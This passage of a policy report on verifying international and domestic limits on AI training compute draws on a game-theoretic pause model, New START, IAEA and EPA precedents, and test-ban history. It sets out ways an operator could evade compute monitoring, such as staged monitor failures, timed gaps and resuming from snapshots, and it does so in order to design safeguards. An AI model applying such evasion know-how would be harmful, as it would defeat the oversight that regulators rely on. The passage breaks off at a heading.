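The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would have the United States and China pause frontier development for five years.

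If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough for deterrence, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, deterrence requires a window of almost 14 months, so the agreement fails from the start. A slow response also uses up the window, so if the leader needs two months to restart its program after a finding, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

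### Deterring a breakout is easier than stopping one

At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that attempted a breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. The 32 percent risk of discovery deters it only because it makes an attempt no better than complying. That may be enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but not one that is desperate or overconfident.

Stopping most breakouts would take far more monitoring than the countries would accept. To limit a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent, they would need ln(10)/12, or about 0.19 findings a month, even at the start of the pause. That is about three and a half times the most they would accept, 0.056, which still gives a breakout a 51 percent chance of success. Halving the cost of monitoring would let them lower that chance to 26 percent.

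An agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe probably needs the stricter standard, because a single successful breakout could defeat its purpose. Negotiators who are told that a monitoring system "deters" violations should also ask how often it would catch one.

### How far to trust the dates

The 18.9-month figure is not a sound basis for setting the length of a real treaty. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Small changes to such inputs greatly change when cooperation ends. Gan assumes a 20 percent risk of catastrophe when one country advances alone. Lowering that to 14 percent raises the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 3.5, and cooperation then ends at about month 10.

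Those risks are also much milder than those in Gan's own simulation of AI development, in which an open race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With the simulated risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a country that discovered a breakout would rather wait than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

The model also counts only the resources spent on monitoring. As Coe and Vaynman argue, inspections can expose military secrets, and that exposure would reduce each country's gain. If it reduced the gain by 0.5, or a third, the critical window would lengthen to about 10.3 months and cooperation would end before month 6. Gan also assumes that every finding is true, so the model leaves out false alarms.

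Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and is still first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the breakout would achieve little. Overtaking matters more if the follower could use a temporary lead, for instance in a military confrontation.

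Other changes would make the problem worse. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the assumed monitoring cost. If compute doubled every three months, a 16-fold increase a year, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Algorithmic progress could bring growth close to that rate. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow fourfold a year, and a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that worked like extra chips would bring the total to 12-fold. A pause should slow algorithmic progress, but universities and companies outside the agreement might continue it.

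The direction of the result is more reliable than the date. In all of Gan's variations that start with a response window, the window is shorter after two years. A monitoring standard that is strict enough on the first day will therefore become too weak unless something else changes. In the main example, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 17 percent for cooperation to remain worthwhile at month 24. Freezing the number of chips would also help, since the window shrinks in the model only because research capacity grows. Gan finds that a verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research would make cooperation safer, and therefore more valuable, and extend it to month 25.5.

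### Would rivals want to cheat?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an agreement on artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could work with verification that is "far from perfect". They think a state would gain little by racing alone, because it would risk war, loss of control over its own system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back unless it expects the other to race.

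In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so verification would mainly need to provide some initial reassurance. But with Gan's values, a state would want to break out even if it were certain that its rival was complying.

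The two models differ mainly in how dangerous it is to go ahead alone. If the risk of catastrophe from a lone breakout were above 34 percent instead of Gan's 20 percent, a breakout would be worth less than mutual restraint, and Gan's game would also become a trust dilemma. The governments' own beliefs about this risk would determine which model applied. Inspectors can count a rival's chips but have no comparable way to check what its leaders believe. If one government put the risk at 40 percent and the other at 20, the second would still need deterring.

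Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples suggests that "far from perfect" may be too optimistic. They imagine a US government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent confident that China would too, which is a demanding standard for verification.

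Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies better to states than to companies. A company that trains a model slightly above 10^26 FLOP without reporting it risks no war and may earn a lot of money, so a domestic regulator still has to deter it. Even between states, the argument relies partly on superintelligence projects needing huge data centers, as they expect, which a rival could easily observe. They acknowledge that distributed training or much more efficient algorithms could change this and make control harder.

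## What should a regime do when verification fails or lapses?

A regulator can lose a check on compute because the law behind it ends, a government withdraws its consent, the tool stops working, or companies stop publishing the figures that outsiders rely on. Each cause leaves different evidence, so each needs a different response. Every case is urgent because a company with 100,000 advanced chips can perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

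### An order that ended before its quarterly reports began

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most capable models on their training plans, security measures and safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified, and in September it proposed requiring the reports quarterly.

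The rule proposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a company to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same duty would have applied to clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven more quarters. BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

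BIS never finished the rule. A February 2026 copy of *Docket No. 240905-0231* from FR Tracker, an independent index of federal rules, lists only the proposal. President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above the reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, was released a month later.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand reports and inspect records and premises to support national defense. Revoking the order did not change that statute, so a later president could order another survey as long as Congress keeps those powers in force. The first survey went out 88 days after Biden signed the order. But a new survey could not recover records that companies had discarded in the meantime.

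### Inspections that never resumed

Verification under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ended in stages. Each country could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and the two exchanged large amounts of data, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, but the two countries kept exchanging data for three years without being able to check it on site.

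In early 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry (measurements from missile test flights), and the United States responded in kind, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes. By the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, each side had gone nearly six years without an inspection, missing about 100.

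President Trump declined to extend New START and called for a modernized replacement. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep talking and develop a follow-on agreement. Both accounts can be right if the talks had not yet become negotiations, but in either case inspectors had no binding limit left to check.

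In Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, lost evidence as well as access. In February 2021, Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency's cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and would release them only if the deal was revived. In June 2022, Iran removed the cameras. The IAEA concluded that it had lost its unbroken record ("continuity of knowledge") of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not restore it. Inspectors who return can count the centrifuges at a known site, but they can't tell how many Iran made and moved elsewhere while monitoring was interrupted.

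### Tools that break and figures that dry up

Technical checks on compute are too new to have a record of failures in use, but some failures are easy to foresee. A verifier who reruns part of a training run may get a slightly different result after a software update and wrongly fail an honest developer. A classifier trained on the power use of one generation of chips may misread the power use of the next. An auditor who misses a developer's switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may count only half the operations.

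US rules on power plant emissions already address lapses in verification. A plant that changes its monitoring equipment may have to recertify it through a series of tests. Once the equipment passes the first test, its readings count provisionally. If the plant misses the deadline for the remaining tests, it must replace those readings with substitute values. A compute regulator could accept readings provisionally after a change of chips or software, until the operator showed that its measuring tool still worked.

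A company may also fake a failure. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes investigating a mismatch in steps. Each step would reveal more information, and the last would have to establish whether the cause was technical error or malice.

Developers can stop publishing compute figures even when verification hasn't failed, because none of the three state laws requires them to release what Meta did about Llama 3.1 405B. Governments also use outside estimates. BIS cited Epoch AI's list of large models when it estimated how many companies its reporting rule would cover.

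Without published details, outsiders have to rely on rougher estimates. Epoch AI's benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, an estimate of 10^26 FLOP could mean anything from 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26, a range too wide to show whether the state laws apply. This kind of lapse has no starting date and nobody announces it. A regulator can avoid it by requiring developers to report their training compute, as the EU does.

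### How long can a gap last?

A gap becomes dangerous once the chips that nobody can observe have had time to perform the number of operations the rule is meant to catch. If that number is *F*, and there are *N* unobserved chips with a peak speed of *s* and utilization *u*, the time is:

T = F / (N × s × u)

For 100,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP a second, about the speed of an H100, and 40 percent utilization:

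10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

| Unobserved chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

The tolerable gap is shorter than these times because the regulator also needs time to investigate and act. If that takes ten days, the gap for a company with 100,000 unobserved chips can be at most 19 days. BIS's proposed timetable was too slow for a company of this size. A developer that decided on a new run just after its 15 April notice would not have had to report it until 15 July, by which time it could have finished three runs of 10^26 FLOP. It could have finished a fourth in the 30 days it had to answer questions.

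Since *N* counts only the chips that nobody can observe, even a crude backup check helps. If a cloud provider can show from its records that 90,000 of the 100,000 chips were serving customers, the time the unobserved chips would need to reach 10^26 FLOP rises from 29 to 289 days.

Better algorithms shorten the tolerable gap in verification. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the 29-day gap shrinks to about 10 days after one year and 3 after two. A legal limit fixed in days would soon be too long.

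Short gaps in verification also add up, because developers save snapshots during training and can resume from them. Ten separate three-day gaps are nearly as useful to a violator as one month-long gap, so a regulator has to limit the total time without verification over a year as well as the length of each gap.

All this assumes the regulator wants to stop a training run before it ends. If the regulator only needs to punish violations afterward, it can tolerate a longer gap in verification, as long as the evidence survives.

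### What to agree on before a check fails

A backup check is worth little if it can fail for the same reason as the main one. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes using cloud providers' records of how much compute each customer uses, which could replace a developer's missing report. But it also says the US government was starting to use Executive Order 14110 to make providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers train highly capable models. To the extent that this duty depended on the order, a president could end both the developers' reports and the backup by revoking it. State laws and contracts with cloud providers would remain in force without a federal order, and in an international agreement, satellite images would still be available if a country refused to admit inspectors.

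Records are easier to protect if collecting them and examining them are separate steps. The network taps in *A system overview* separate the two by giving the verifier only hashes while the operator keeps the data. If a dispute stopped inspections for six months but left the taps running, the verifier could later ask for any of the data from that period and check it against the hashes. If someone switched the taps off, the hashes would stop arriving, and the verifier would know when the gap began.

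An operator could still withhold its records, as Iran did with its recordings. Hashes reveal whether a record has been altered, but they can't force the operator to hand it over. An agreement would therefore need to state the consequences of refusing, or let a third party hold an encrypted copy.

Seals can help inspectors establish some facts without any data. An inspector can seal a storeroom of spare chips or a switched-off rack, then return months later to check whether anyone has opened it. The draft expresses doubt that any seal can yet reliably stop a highly capable state, so it describes seals as a useful extra layer and proposes adding cameras, sensors or guards.

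When access returns, inspectors need to take a fresh inventory before they resume routine checks. Suppose a company had 100,000 chips before the gap and inspectors now find 96,000. The missing 4,000 could perform 10^25 operations in about 72 days, so inspectors would learn little about the company's total compute by sampling the work of the remaining chips until the company had explained where the others went.

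An inventory taken after a gap in verification can't show what the chips did during it, because a chip that trained an undeclared model is still in its rack, whereas diverted uranium would be missing from the next count. Evidence about the gap has to come from a running total, such as the reading on an electricity meter. At 700 watts a chip, a 29-day run on 100,000 chips uses about 49 gigawatt-hours. If a sealed meter recorded only 15 gigawatt-hours over the whole gap, nobody could have carried out that run there on those chips. If it recorded 60 gigawatt-hours, the company would have to show what the chips were doing.

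### How power plants fill in missing hours

Some hours will remain unexplained, and a regulator has to decide what to assume about them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has faced this question with power plants since the 1990s. Its rule, 40 CFR Part 75, requires most large coal, oil and gas plants to account for their emissions for every hour they operate. Many do so with continuous monitors in the smokestack. Most of these plants are in trading programs that require them to surrender an allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides they report, so overstating emissions costs them money.

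If a monitor fails, the plant fills in the missing hours using a formula that depends on the monitor's availability. Availability is the share of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours (a year of nonstop running) that have valid data. The plant recalculates it every hour, looking back no further than three years. Hours covered by a certified backup monitor count as valid, according to *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

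As availability falls, the substitute values get worse for the plant. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gives these values for sulfur dioxide:

| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
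| 80% to below 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | The same |

Suppose the monitor breaks down at a plant that runs nonstop and has never lost an hour of data before. The plant's readings had averaged 400 parts per million, with a 90th percentile of 500, a 95th percentile of 560 and a maximum of 700. The most it could produce is 2,000. For the first 18 days, it reports 500 for every missing hour, or 1.25 times its average. It then reports 560 until day 36, when the monitor's availability drops below 90 percent, and 700 until day 73, when availability drops below 80 percent. After that it reports 2,000, so it needs five times as many allowances as it would at its average.

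The missing hours continue to lower the plant's calculated availability after the monitor is repaired, until the plant has operated for another 8,760 hours. After a 73-day failure, availability would not start to rise for almost ten months, and during that time the plant would have to fill even a brief new gap with one of the two harshest values.

A plant with pollution controls may use lower values if it can show that the controls were working properly while the monitor was down.

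Plants' emissions data are rarely missing. EPA (2021) found that plants used substitute values for 0.6 percent of about 181 million hours of data from 2015 to 2019. About 42 percent of the substitutes came from methods that were highly likely to overstate emissions. In a separate analysis, EPA (2021) found that median availability for the four main measurements was above 99.5 percent in 2020. EPA points out that the rule gives plants a reason to keep their monitors running. The figures are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it, because EPA did not compare these plants with similar ones that faced no such penalty.

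### Would the same rule work for compute?

Compute suits this approach in one respect, because the maximum output of a set of chips is easy to calculate. At 60 percent utilization, a generous assumption, 100,000 chips perform at most 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. A regulator that could not monitor the chips for a month could assume that the company had used all of those operations for a single training run.

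Counting unlogged chip-hours as capabilities work would work best under a cap on the share of compute a company may use for that purpose. Suppose the cap is 15 percent and a company reports 10 percent, but its logs miss 7 percent of its chip-hours. If the auditor counts all the missing hours as capabilities work, the total is 17 percent, and the company is over the cap. The company then gains nothing by leaving work out of the log. However, this method can't count chip-hours in a data center the auditor doesn't know about.

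It fits compute thresholds less well because they don't charge for each operation. Adding 10^26 FLOP to the account of a company that has already reported a model of 10^27 FLOP changes nothing. The same addition, perhaps made because of a faulty sensor, would bring a small developer under a state law for the first time.

Part 75's milder values also assume that the missing hours resembled the hours around them. That is reasonable for a boiler that burns the same coal every day, but a company can switch a cluster from serving customers to training a model within hours. Someone planning an undeclared run could serve customers for a month and then let the monitor fail, and the regulator would fill the gap as if the cluster were still serving customers. For compute, the regulator should assume the worst case much sooner than Part 75 does.

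A compute regime would need a faster timetable than Part 75's anyway. Under Part 75, a monitor with a perfect record can be out for 36 days before the highest recorded value is substituted for the missing data, and for 73 days before the maximum possible value is. 100,000 chips need only 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. Even matching the plants' average record, with 0.6 percent of the year's data missing, might not be good enough. That is about 53 hours, in which 100,000 chips could perform 7.6 × 10^24 operations, or three quarters of the EU's threshold. A million chips could perform more than seven times the threshold in the same period.

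The most serious difference is that no payment makes up for an untested model that could help someone build a weapon. A power plant that pays for the maximum has no reason to limit its emissions until the monitor works again, but it has at least bought allowances for everything it could have emitted. A company that has to accept the worst-case figure for its training compute also has no reason to train less.

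When a cautious assumption about compute is entered in the accounts, the regulator should therefore also investigate. The company would have to show what the chips had done, using meter readings, customer bills or stored records, and the regulator could withhold approval of its next large run until it did. BIS's rule on remote access already shifts the burden of proof in a similar way, by presuming the worst when a data center's answers are incomplete.

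### When the company is not at fault

In the spring of 2020, EPA had to decide who should pay when plants missed monitor tests through no fault of their own. Plants must test their monitors regularly and report substitute values if they miss a deadline. Most use outside contractors for some of the tests. When the pandemic restricted travel and access to plants, about 1,000 generating units had tests due between April and June. Some operators would have had to choose between higher costs and bringing in contractors who might infect essential staff.

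In the Federal Register (2020), EPA announced an exception that expired after 180 days. A plant that missed a test because of pandemic restrictions could keep reporting its real readings, if those would otherwise have been valid. It had to document the reason, notify EPA, certify that it met the conditions and carry out the test as soon as practicable. EPA said it would publish summaries of these notices. EPA reasoned that a penalty can't make a plant test sooner if the delay is outside its control.

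EPA made no exception for missing data, so a plant whose monitor recorded nothing still had to report substitute values during the pandemic. EPA could accept untested readings for a few months because it still had readings, and it wanted operators to keep their equipment running even in an emergency.

The same distinction would work for compute. If a regulator has no inspectors to send, a company that keeps recording should not be penalized for their absence, and the regulator can examine the records later. If an update from a chip maker disables the monitoring software, the company did nothing wrong, but it is still better placed than the regulator to install a second monitor or delay the update. It should not be fined, but it should have to account for the missing hours, because an undeclared training run is equally dangerous whoever caused the gap.

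A regime should also write its exceptions before it needs them. EPA could already excuse individual plants on request, but it found that power of little use in the pandemic because hundreds of operators had to decide at once whether to postpone a test, and none could predict how EPA would answer. Compute regulators would have even less time. A single faulty update could disable the same monitor in every data center on the same day, and if requests took a month to settle, the training run that the monitor was meant to detect could finish first.

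Between rival states, no regulator can decide who bears the burden of a lapse, and assuming the worst can itself do harm. In Gan's model of a pause, the threat to restart development deters a secret breakout. If an accidentally severed cable cut off monitoring for a month and each side assumed the worst, both might restart. An agreement could reduce that risk by giving a state a few days to restore the data or admit inspectors before the other side may respond. The number of days would depend on how many chips are unmonitored. For 100,000 chips, it could not be much more than two weeks.

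If a regime is lenient about failures that aren't a company's fault, companies have a reason to stage them. Publishing every claimed failure, as EPA said it would do with delayed tests, makes staged ones easier to spot. An operator that reports ten accidental outages a year stands out if competitors with the same equipment each report one.

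## What happened when monitoring improved in other fields?

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the yield (explosive energy) of a test at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb's. Each side could easily detect the other's large tests from abroad because they shook the ground like earthquakes. Measuring the yield was harder, and the treaty did not take effect until December 1990.

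The choice of 150 kilotons had little to do with measurement. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state raised it to 150 after learning overnight that the defense secretary insisted on that figure. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits.

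Neither side had to observe the limit until 1976, which gave them time to finish a companion treaty on explosions for civil engineering. In the meantime, the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the limit and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. The treaty also allowed each side to exceed the limit slightly by accident once or twice a year, because designers can't predict a yield exactly.

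### How geology looked like cheating

Seismologists estimate a yield by averaging the strength of the ground waves at many stations into a magnitude, *M*. They convert this into a yield in kilotons, *q*, with the formula:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

The United States derived the constants *A* and *B* from explosions of known yield, namely its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet test therefore produced stronger waves than a Nevada test of the same size, and without a correction the formula overstated the Soviet yield. A 1965 test in Alaska had already shown how large the error could be, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

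In 1977, a scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring center accepted that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction. To be fairly sure of never underestimating a test's yield, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. The US government kept its real constants secret, but if magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield and the right correction is 0.35, a 150-kiloton Soviet test would look like 410 kilotons with no correction and 250 with half the correction.

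The panel had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer violations. From 1981 to 1990, US administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact and used them to argue against signing agreements without ironclad verification. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account for differences between the test sites.

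Officials also misinterpreted the random error in seismic estimates. Experts considered the estimates accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below and the same chance of being measured at 600 or above, and a government planning to cheat could not control which way the error went.

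Averaging the estimates from many tests reduces random error. If a country carried out ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and the errors were independent, the average estimate (on a logarithmic scale) would fall between about 120 and 187 kilotons in 95 percent of cases. But averaging does not reduce bias. If only half the correction were applied, the estimates for the ten tests would still average about 250 kilotons and look like a pattern of cheating.

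The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, examined the whole record. When analysts used a smaller bias correction than the data supported, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit. About as many US tests seemed to exceed it when analysts applied the same method. The study concluded that the results were consistent with the scatter expected if both countries were complying.

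The 1993 history by van der Vink and Paine is not independent confirmation, because van der Vink directed that study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group that was helping to monitor Soviet tests. Statistical studies by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) are better support, because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and relied on testing them. Those studies also found the Soviet record consistent with the limit.

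### The joint experiment of 1988

The surest way to remove the bias was to calibrate by recording the ground waves from a few Soviet explosions of known yield. The treaty required the two sides to exchange data on two tests for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban. Senators later hesitated to ratify it, partly because they doubted the measurements, and without ratification they did not get the data that would have improved them.

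President Reagan wanted to add an on-site method called CORRTEX. A crew drills a hole about ten meters from the bomb and lowers a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and its speed gives the yield. The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, set out the case that remote seismic methods were too inaccurate to verify the treaty.

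CORRTEX had its own sources of error. An error of one meter in the distance to the cable could change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could match CORRTEX if the United States calibrated the Soviet site and combined several kinds of wave. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is:

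F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Three methods with a factor of 2 therefore give a combined factor of about 1.5. Calibration would bring it down further, to about 1.3.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own on-site method to measure two nuclear tests, one in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. CORRTEX, the US method, put the Nevada test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. US officials insisted that the yield was under the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. A true yield of 140 kilotons was well within CORRTEX's margin of error, but by the standard US officials had applied to Soviet tests, the Nevada test might have counted as a likely violation. For the Kazakhstan test, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic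 and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, says the success of the experiments led to ratification. Van der Vink and Paine think measurement was never the main obstacle. They quote a former Pentagon official who said opponents of a full test ban liked CORRTEX because it was useless for finding secret tests, so discussing it used up time. They also point out that the US government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet test.

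These accounts are compatible. The experiment gave both governments measurements they had made together, and by February 1990 the United States no longer alleged "likely" violations in its report on Soviet compliance. But no experiment could settle whether the United States wanted to keep testing. Private scientists had moved faster than the governments. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to install three seismic stations around the Kazakhstan site. The White House later rejected a proposal for an official network of 12 stations while complaining that seismologists lacked data from the Soviet Union.

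The new verification protocol gave each side the right to take on-site and seismic measurements of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons. It came into force with the treaty on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the United States never used the protocol to measure a Soviet explosion.

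By then the limit also mattered less because large tests had lost some of their military value. Missiles had become more accurate, and designers had learned to extrapolate from smaller tests. Algorithmic progress similarly makes a compute threshold matter less.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors in Iraq were checking only what the country had declared, so accurate measurement was not enough. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA sends inspectors to verify the amounts and locations. LLNL notes that the IAEA routinely verified Iraq's civilian activities but had limited authority to investigate anything undeclared.

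After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large weapons program in Iraq, far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected (Hirsch 2004). The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, says Iraq had worked at both declared and undeclared sites and might have produced a weapon in late 1993 if nobody had discovered the program.

In 1992 the IAEA began checking North Korea's first declaration, and two new tools soon proved useful. One was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory to test for the microscopic particles that nuclear work leaves behind. The other was satellite imagery. US images indicated that a two-story building had become a one-story building. The IAEA then asked for a special inspection, but North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty, so inspectors could not investigate their suspicions on site.

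According to PNNL, a US government laboratory that trains nuclear specialists, one member state already used environmental sampling before the IAEA developed its own capability. From 1993 to 1995, an IAEA program called 93+2 worked out how to strengthen inspections. The IAEA could adopt some measures under its existing authority, but others needed new legal rights. It set out those rights in the Model Additional Protocol, which it adopted on 15 May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

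An Additional Protocol lets inspectors take environmental samples beyond declared sites and requires states to provide more information, including on exports and imports. Inspectors can also demand access to a suspicious location much more easily. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also lists mundane improvements, such as multiple-entry visas for inspectors. Each country decides whether to accept a protocol. By December 2021, 138 had put one into effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

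Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, complained that the international community too often waits for a crisis before it acts (Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*). Iraq fits, because the gap in the inspectors' authority had existed for years before anyone closed it.

### Fewer inspections for some countries

The wider checks also allowed the IAEA to inspect some declared facilities less often. It can do this after drawing a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can draw that conclusion if it finds no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

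A violator needs several things at once. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but nobody can use that plutonium in a bomb without a plant to separate it from the fuel. If inspectors are confident that a country has no hidden plant, they can safely take longer to detect missing fuel.

The IAEA later developed this idea into the "state-level approach", in which it designs inspections for a country as a whole, based on factors such as the country's facilities, its technical abilities and the ways it could obtain material for a weapon. Russia and several other governments objected because they feared the IAEA would make subjective judgments, rely on intelligence from hostile governments and treat some countries more leniently for political reasons. The IAEA answered that it applies the same objectives to every country and uses only objective, technical factors to decide how to meet them.

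The two sides disagreed about what equal treatment means. In the earlier example of an undeclared run on 3,200 chips, a random check of 93 chips has a 95 percent chance of finding the run at a company with 100,000 chips, but only a 26 percent chance at one with a million. Checking the same number of chips at both companies therefore gives the larger one a much better chance of escaping detection. An equal chance of detection seems fairer, provided the companies can see and contest the auditor's calculation. Russia's objection is strongest where a factor depends on secret information, because the inspected country can't check that information.

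### How far does the comparison hold for AI?

The fullest comparison is Baker's (2023) *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, written before Baker worked on the RAND paper about the four claims. Baker argues that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has overcome. This preparation means developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and building a limited verification system that governments can quickly extend.

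All the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

Even a weak reporting rule can produce useful evidence, because a false report gives inspectors details to check. Baker cites Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the barite's purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA thought was very likely a secret reactor. For the same reason, a compute report that lists every site and its chips would be harder to falsify than one that gives only a total.

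Baker finds that the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, but that each faced at most a few known attempts at a serious violation. This makes the safety record less reassuring than it sounds. Even if inspectors caught three out of three attempts, the true detection probability could be as low as 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The record would also omit any violations that nobody detected.

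Baker's optimism depends on chip checks that are still mostly being researched. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) use nuclear inspections as a model for a system that could halt large training runs, and they too concede that some of their hardware mechanisms are not ready to use. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) find precedents for ten possible methods but warn that the hardware-based ones lack the decades-long record of satellites or inspections.

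#### Physical evidence

Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Advanced chips are far more numerous, and a training run leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. Once the operator of an undeclared data center has deleted its files, inspectors would therefore find much less evidence there than at a secret enrichment plant.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the related objection that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. This objection is strong for rules about what a model can do but weaker for compute thresholds, because chip-hours and electricity are also physical quantities. The 30 percent margin that the EU allows for compute estimates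 is similar to the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX.

#### Calibration that expires

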